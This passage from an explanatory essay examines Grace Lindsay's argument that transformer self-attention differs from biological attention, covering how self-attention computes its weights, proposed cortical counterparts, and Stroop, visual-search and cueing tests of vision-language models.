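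The context vector is limited in size, but the network doesn't save any computation, because it encodes every source word in full and then scores all of them again for each word it writes. An eye, by contrast, takes in fine detail from only one spot at a time.

### How close the other counterparts are

Lindsay judges the match closest in visual spatial attention. In "hard" attention, a network processes one part of an image and leaves out the rest. A network from 2014 took a series of glimpses, each sharp in the middle and blurred towards the edges like the view from a human eye, and used what it had gathered so far to choose where to look next. This closely resembles overt attention, in which the eyes move. Some captioning networks with hard attention are less similar, because they process the whole image before choosing which location to pass to the decoder, so they have no equivalent of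 eye movements.

"Soft" attention gives each location a weight and multiplies the activity of every unit at that location by that weight. Lindsay compares this to covert attention because both change how the input is processed without changing the input, and because physiologists find that covert attention also multiplies neurons' responses.

Other networks re-weight whole feature maps, as Lindsay and Miller did, which corresponds to feature-based attention. One of them answers questions about pictures and uses the wording of the question to determine how much to scale each map.

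Lindsay notes that subjects in experiments on feature-based attention usually get a cue, whereas most of the networks get none. These networks calculate their weights from the image, to do better at a task that never changes. She thinks the difference "may only be superficial", because experimenters use cues to know where attention is, and brains constantly direct attention without them outside the laboratory.

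This is plausible for everyday vision, but the difference matters for interpreting a model. A network that has already processed the image can use its weights to suppress a distractor it has detected, as the controlling network of Hu and Jacobs later did. A subject with only a cue must instead prepare for a target anywhere. The question-answering network is closer to a cued experiment than most, since the question does not depend on what is in the picture. Cueing effects can also arise without built-in attention. Srivastava and colleagues found this with visual cues, and *A Task-Optimized Vision–Language Neural Network Produces Human-Like Linguistic Cueing* (Skaza, Shehabi and Eckstein, 2026) reports the same for verbal cues.

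Squeeze-and-excitation networks also re-weight feature maps, but the weight of each map depends on the activity of the other maps in the same layer, not on a later stage or a goal. Lindsay therefore compares them to horizontal connections within a visual area, through which neurons adjust one another's responses, rather than to top-down attention.

Her example for memory is the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate store of vectors. To retrieve something, the network produces a vector as a cue, weights each stored vector by its similarity to the cue, and takes the weighted sum. This resembles neuroscientists' models of associative memory, in which part of a pattern brings back the whole. Lindsay thinks it suggests how a brain could attend to a memory once it has a cue. The relation to biology is less clear for how the brain produces the cue.

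Lindsay likens networks that process the same image differently for different tasks to the Stroop test, in which people see colour names in mismatched ink and must either read the word or name the ink. She found no obvious counterpart to arousal in machines.

### What engineers could borrow

Neuroscientists have worked hard to learn how attention changes neurons, but Lindsay doubted that much of this work would help engineers. Many of the changes, such as greater synchrony and less variable firing, make sense mainly as ways to get a clearer signal from noisy, spiking neurons, which ordinary artificial networks don't have. Training can also find whatever changes in activity improve performance on a well-defined task, so there is less need to copy them from a brain.

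She made some exceptions. Attention affects late visual areas more than early ones but can act very early in hearing, so it might be worth choosing carefully the stage at which it acts in a network. Networks that combine sight and sound could connect the two streams before the final stage, since a cue in one sense also shifts attention in another. In spiking networks, attention could control more, including the timing of individual spikes. Butkus and colleagues have since reproduced attention's effects on firing variability and noise correlations in a convolutional network. It is unclear whether these effects would be useful to an engineer who doesn't care about energy or noise.

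Lindsay expected more from the study of where the brain directs attention and why. An agent with several possible goals has to choose what to look at, which task to do and whether to do anything at all. She suggested that designers look at theories in which the brain weighs the expected benefit of control against its effort, and at curiosity, which draws animals to new and surprising things. She also thought some apparent defects of human attention were worth keeping. For example, a sudden danger can still distract a person absorbed in a task, and a machine might need to be distractible in the same way.

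The most direct approach is to copy human attention. Her example was *Learning what and where to attend* (2018), in which people marked the parts of photographs that mattered most for recognising the object. Training a network's attention on these marks improved its recognition and made the features it used more like those people use. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) extended this work with a training method that can be added to any deep network. It also reports that, across three datasets, there was a trade-off between a network's accuracy and its agreement with people about which features matter, and that the new method shifted this trade-off.

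Hard attention has also returned on a much larger scale. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, built a system that looks quickly at the whole image, picks regions to examine closely, and stops when it has seen enough. It matched the usual accuracy on seven standard benchmarks with between a quarter and an eighth of the computation, and on recognising signs in road scenes with one twenty-eighth. In a search task with changing targets it succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with about 20% for earlier glimpse-based models. This is quite literally flexible control of a limited resource. This approach remains unusual, and Wang and colleagues complain that most vision systems still process every part of an image equally. They trace the idea to a 2015 article by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey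 Hinton, so it would be wrong to credit Lindsay's review with the revival.

Lindsay helped to organise *All Things Attention*, a 2022 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Several of its questions come directly from the review, including whether the anatomy of attention could guide the design of neural networks and whether attention could stop a network from losing old skills as it learns new ones.

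That second question relates to a gap she pointed out in 2020. In people, attention affects what enters memory. Most artificial networks with attention stop learning when their training ends, so attention can't affect what they learn after that. *Titans* (2025) describes a language model with a memory that keeps changing while the model is in use. The more surprising an input is, the more it alters the memory. The model measures surprise by a gradient, roughly how much the memory would have to change to accommodate the input. Lindsay remarked that it is not always clear how to calculate surprise, and this is one way to do it, although the paper cites research on human long-term memory as its inspiration. How well the model works is hard to establish. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, found the original results difficult to reproduce because the paper came without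 code and left several design choices unclear.

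## The argument that transformer attention is not biological attention

Self-attention is now far more common than the early translation mechanism, which Lindsay found closer to biological attention. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer around self-attention in their 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, and nearly all of today's chatbots are transformers.

### How self-attention works

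A transformer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector. Self-attention gives every word a new vector that includes information from the words around it. In the sentence "Anna found her phone", for instance, the new vector for "her" should reflect that the phone is Anna's.

The network first multiplies each word's vector by three grids of learned weights to produce a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what kind of information would help interpret the word, the key describes what kind of information the word can supply, and the value is that information.

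To update "her", the network compares its query with the key of every word in the sentence, including its own. The comparison is a dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. If the query for "her" is (1, 2, 0, 1) and the key for "Anna" is (2, 2, 1, 0), the dot product is 2 + 4 + 0 + 0, or 6. The network divides this by the square root of the vectors' length, so that long vectors don't produce extreme scores. Softmax then turns the scores into weights, and the new vector is the weighted sum of the values:

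*w*ⱼ = softmax(*q* · *k*ⱼ ÷ √*d*)

*z* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *q* is the query of the word being updated, *k*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ are the key and value of word *j*, and *d* is the length of the queries and keys. Suppose the dot products for "Anna", "found", "her" and "phone" are 6, 0, 2 and 2. If *d* is 4, the network divides them by √4 = 2 to get 3, 0, 1 and 1, and softmax gives weights of about 0.76, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.10. If the first numbers in the four values are 10, 0, 5 and 0, the new vector's first number is about 8.1, most of which comes from "Anna".

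The network updates all four words at the same time. Each layer has several attention heads that carry out this procedure in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values, so one head can link pronouns to names while another links verbs to objects. In the encoder of a translation model, a word can draw on the words before and after it, but in a chatbot it can draw only on itself and earlier words.

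### Recurrence, top-down signals and convolution

Lindsay's argument, made in a single paragraph of the 2020 review, starts with recurrence, in which a network's activity feeds back into the network. The brain depends on recurrence to process sequences such as sentences and to select what to attend to. The decoder of Bahdanau and colleagues was recurrent too, and its state after each word influenced the next set of weights. A transformer's encoder takes in all the words in parallel and passes information only from one layer to the next.

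That is an accurate description of the encoder, but a chatbot also writes. It adds each word it produces to the text and uses the longer text to produce the next word, so its output does affect its later attention weights. This loop is more restricted than the brain's because a word can draw only on earlier words, so nothing the chatbot writes later can change how it has already represented the start of the text.

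Lindsay next argues that self-attention has no obvious top-down signal. The words in the encoder influence one another sideways, with no influence from the decoder. She limits this objection to self-attention, noting that the transformer's decoder has a further attention mechanism that draws on the encoded sentence, much as in the older networks.

A prompt can act much like a cue in a psychology experiment. If a user asks a chatbot to list only the prices in a document, the instruction is part of the same sequence as the document, and self-attention can carry its influence to everything that follows. But that influence moves forward through the layers, like all the other information. What the network has computed about the instruction by layer 20 can affect layer 21 but not layer 5, whereas feedback in the brain reaches early visual areas. And if the instruction comes after the document,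 the network has already represented the document without it.

Lindsay then points out that in some circumstances self-attention implements a convolution, the ordinary feedforward operation of a CNN. For example, one head could always put all its weight on the previous word, a second on the current word, and a third on the next. Together they would apply a fixed filter three words wide, because the attention weights don't depend on what the words are.

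Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier and colleagues, whom Lindsay cites, proved that self-attention with enough heads can reproduce any convolutional layer. They also found that networks trained on images often learn heads that act roughly like convolutional filters. But this doesn't describe self-attention in general. A head that links "her" to "Anna" has to find the name wherever it is in the sentence, which a fixed filter can't do. Self-attention can therefore be flexible or rigid, depending on training.

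### Encoding or selection

Lindsay concludes from these points that self-attention is more about creating a good encoding than about selecting what a task needs under limited resources. One objection is that the attention weights add up to 1, so the words compete for them, and she treats this same property as a sign of a limited resource when she discusses encoder-decoder attention.

In self-attention, though, the limit applies separately to every word and every head. Four vectors go into a layer and four come out, and a word that gets little weight from "her" still keeps its own vector and may get a lot of weight from another word. The network doesn't save computation either, because it compares every query with every key, which takes 16 comparisons for four words and a million for a thousand. Lindsay's conclusion therefore seems right for an encoder, but less clearly right for the last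 position in a chatbot's text, where a single vector has to gather whatever the network needs to choose the next word. That vector is a bottleneck quite similar to the context vector in translation.

Lindsay suggests that the closest psychological analogue of self-attention is priming, in which one stimulus changes how a person processes a later one. People may recognise "doctor" faster after "hospital" than after "school". The analogy captures how context changes an encoding without anyone choosing to attend. It fits a chatbot better than the encoder she was discussing, because priming works forwards in time, whereas words in an encoder also change the representation of earlier words. Priming also isn't cleanly separate from attention. Her review cites evidence that priming by meaning occurs only if people attended to the first stimulus.

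The review also draws a parallel with reading, in which people's eyes sometimes jump back to an earlier part of the text, especially to find what a pronoun refers to. This overt attention resembles the link from "her" to "Anna" more than priming does. But readers look back only when they need to, whereas a transformer compares every pair of words in every layer.

### Counterparts in the brain

Some neuroscientists share Lindsay's view that the name "attention" is misleading. In *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in The Transmitter, Dean Buonomano writes that self-attention measures how strongly all pairs of words are related, while attention in the brain changes processing to suit expectations or deliberate choices. He also doubts that neurons could easily carry out self-attention. Most steps in a neural network multiply activity by fixed connection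 weights, but self-attention multiplies queries by keys, which are both activity.

König and Negrello (2026), in *The neuroscience of transformers*, find this multiplication less foreign to the brain, because neuroscientists have long used multiplication to explain how neurons combine different sources of information, including in the feature similarity gain model. The circuit that Lindsay built with Rubin and Miller also shows that neurons can approximate multiplication just by adding input. Multiplication alone is therefore a weak objection. It is harder to imagine the brain comparing every element with every other, because that would require a great many long-range connections.

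König and Negrello then propose a mapping from transformers to the cortex. In their mapping, a word corresponds to a cortical column, a narrow block of tissue that runs through the cortex's six layers. Values correspond to the signals that pass from layer 4, which receives input from the thalamus, up to layers 2 and 3. Keys correspond to sideways connections between columns. Queries correspond to long-range feedback that arrives in layer 1 and carries goals and predictions. The weights correspond to changes in neurons' gain.

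König and Negrello offer this as a hypothesis to test, not as a claim that the cortex computes the transformer's equations. They also concede much of Lindsay's case. In their account of the cortex, queries carry top-down goals, but an encoder computes its queries from the words themselves. They acknowledge that a standard transformer receives no such feedback during a pass and that the cortex is strongly recurrent. Their mapping makes the two systems look alike partly by giving the transformer's queries a top-down source that Lindsay said was missing.

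In 2024, Lyle Muller, Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski compared self-attention with waves of activity that travel across the cortex. A transformer can relate a word to earlier ones because the whole sequence is available at once, but the brain receives speech and other input bit by bit. They suggested that the waves could preserve the recent past as a spatial pattern, which would let neurons combine the present input with what came before. If they are right, the brain has a counterpart to what self-attention achieves, but the similarity is in handling context over time, which is close to Lindsay's own description of self-attention as a way of building an encoding.

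### Whether the models can attend

A system without a brain-like mechanism could still be good at attending. Lindsay takes up this question in a project on vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. In a post on a neuroscience mailing list, Lindsay (2025) sought a researcher to study how well these models can selectively process relevant sensory information. In its announcement, the Lindsay Lab defines attention as the ability to flexibly guide sensory processing, "not the specific Transformer mechanism", and plans to study the models with methods from psychology and neuroscience.

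Other researchers have already tried some of those methods. Suketu Patel and Jin Fan of the City University of New York, with Hongbin Wang, used the Stroop test of mismatched colour words, showing models images of word lists and asking them to name the ink colours. According to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named 91% of mismatched colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held steady up to twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. When a list contained both matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones dropped to nearly zero. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results.

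The models failed when they had to name the colour of a word that spelled a different colour. Poor colour vision can't explain this, because they named the colours of strings of Xs almost perfectly. They could also read the words in long lists. People are slower on mismatched words, but they can keep naming colours through a long list.

The paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, concludes that transformer attention is "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflicts over long contexts. Patel was more cautious in an interview quoted in Dolan (2026), *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, saying that more training data would probably let the models handle longer lists, and that models which write code to solve the task tend to get it right. Patel regards code as a way of avoiding the test, and thinks extra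 training would produce a skill specific to the task instead of general control. Patel may be right, but if the same architecture can pass after more training, the failure reflects what these models had learned by the time of the test rather than a limit of the architecture.

The abstract also reports that the models fail to increase control as interference rises. Psychologists test for this more specifically by looking for conflict adaptation, in which people do better on a mismatched item if the previous one was also mismatched. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) says it is poorly understood whether the models do the same. Lengthening the list is a rougher measure, because it also puts more text and answers between the instruction and the next word.

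Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show how much the wording of the instruction matters in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*. They tested small models with public weights on ten colour names, shown one at a time in each of ten inks. When they asked only for the ink colour, Qwen2-VL got it right for 60% of mismatched words, those whose ink differed from the colour they named. When they also told it to ignore the written word, accuracy fell to 31%, perhaps because mentioning the word made it more influential. Over a wider set of prompts, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. A single score for a model's ability to attend therefore means little unless the prompt is reported with it.

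Teker and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP picked the right caption for the written word 97.8% of the time, but for the ink colour only about 20% of the time. When they scrambled the letters into a meaningless string, it chose the ink colour about 78% of the time. The word's identity had a stronger and more separable effect on CLIP's vector for the image than the colour did. Altering the vector along directions related to the word reliably changed CLIP's preferences, while altering it along directions related to colour had much less effect.

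Some of the trouble therefore starts in the encoding of the image, before any instruction can have an effect. This explains the pull towards the word but not the failure to overcome it. People also have far more practice at reading words than at naming colours, and the Stroop test measures how well they overcome that habit. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that extra computation helps models overcome such conflicts. Whether that counts as attention or as a way around it depends partly on the definition. Lindsay's definition seems to allow it, since devoting more computation to a harder case is a flexible use of a resource.

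### Visual search

Newer models do much better at finding one object among many. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models whether a display contained a red T. In the easy version, all the other letters were black Ts, so the target stood out by colour. In the hard version, they were red Ls and black Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone identified the target. All the models were perfect on the easy version. On the hard one, with 32 letters, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time.

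People take longer on the hard version as the number of letters grows, but not on the easy one. Psychologists take this as a sign that people must attend to the letters in the hard version more or less one at a time. Models have no comparable reaction time, so Wick counted the tokens, or pieces of text, that they produced while reasoning. GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each extra letter in the hard version when the target was present, but its token use hardly changed in the easy one. Moderately blurring the letters did not raise the number of tokens per extra letter, so GPT-5.5 wasn't using them mainly to make out small shapes.

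The resemblance to people is only partial. People's search times rise almost three times as steeply with the number of letters when there is no target as when there is one, since they have to check more of the display before answering no. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, using 2.9 extra tokens per letter when the target was absent and 5.0 when it was present. Wick takes this reversal as evidence that the models don't check item by item. But when all the letters were black and GPT-5.5 had to find a T among Ls, it showed the human pattern, with 12.5 extra tokens per letter when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present. The reversal may therefore depend more on the display than on a general difference in how the model searches.

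Claude Opus 4.8 used three or four tokens on each trial of that task, however many letters there were, and was always right. It may have searched in a way that token counts can't capture, or it may not have needed a serial search. Either way, a model can match human accuracy on a classic test of attention without showing the pattern of effort that made the test informative about people.

Tests with cues have a similar weakness. Skaza and colleagues had people listen to a spoken cue such as "attend left" and then detect a line tilted by about 15 degrees, with a less tilted line as a distractor. The cue was right 80% of the time. People's hit rate was 10.2 percentage points higher after a correct cue than after a wrong one, and a small network that combined images with language showed a difference of 9.8 points. Both also gained more from direct cues than from ones like "ignore 3 o'clock".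 But Skaza and colleagues trained the network on the same task with the same cue reliability, so it could learn how useful each cue was, whereas a person can follow such a cue the first time.

Large models come closer to this, since a user can give them a new goal in words. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared maps of the places that models and people prioritised in the same images. Qwen's and Gemma's maps were more like the human maps when the model and the people were given the same goal. If the target is in the image, this similarity may show only that the model can locate a named object. Images without the target are a stricter test, because the model has to predict where such an object would be likely to appear.

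### Attention weights and where people look

Self-attention may still be how these models attend. Researchers often inspect its weights to see what a model is using, although Lindsay warned in 2020 that the weights don't always explain a network's behaviour.

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, compared models' attention weights with human eye movements. They trained four models that differed only in the type of encoder and decoder, and recorded where 49 people looked in 200 images while doing the same two description tasks as the models. Models with recurrent decoders reached 81–89% of the best agreement the human data allowed, compared with 47–74% for those with transformer decoders.

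This fits Lindsay's view that the older, recurrent form of attention was closer to biology. But the recurrent decoders' maps were spread out and barely changed with the task, while the transformer decoders' maps were sharper and changed more. If attention is defined as flexible control, the transformers better fit the most important part of the definition. The weights also predicted activity in the visual cortex better than in the parietal cortex, which neuroscientists often associate with the control of attention.

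A match between attention weights and eye movements can't show that the weights determine what a model does. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau tested whether they do by changing the weights. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips and asked about one panel at a time. They searched its 1,152 attention heads for those whose weights moved to whichever panel the question was about. The weights of these heads also moved from panel to panel with the story when the model described the whole strip.

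Gandikota and Bau then forced the top 100 of these heads to favour a different panel, without changing the image, the question or the other heads. The model's answer described the new panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Redirecting randomly chosen heads did not have this effect. Gandikota and Bau found similar heads in several other families of models, but not in the LLaVA family or in Bunny.

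This is probably the best evidence that self-attention can support something like covert spatial attention. The image stays the same, the question determines which part of it the model uses, and intervening on the weights changes the answer, much as stimulating the frontal eye field can shift a monkey's attention. This doesn't refute Lindsay's argument, which was about what the mechanism does by design. Fewer than a tenth of the heads in this model behaved this way, and they did so because of training. But the name "attention" is less misleading for some heads in some trained models than for self-attention in general.

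### Attention as an indicator of consciousness

Attention also matters to the question of whether an AI system could be conscious. Lindsay co-wrote *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 report led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, which drew up a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. One indicator is a predictive model of the system's own attention. It comes from Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, which holds that the brain uses a simplified model of its attention to control it. Self-attention alone doesn't satisfy this indicator, because computing attention weights is different from representing and predicting them. Two more indicators come from global workspace theory, in which a workspace of limited capacity makes selected information available to the rest of the system. They require selective attention to control what enters the workspace,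 and attention that depends on the system's current state so that it can consult its parts in turn. The report concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness. Its 2025 successor, *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*, also derives indicators from theories.
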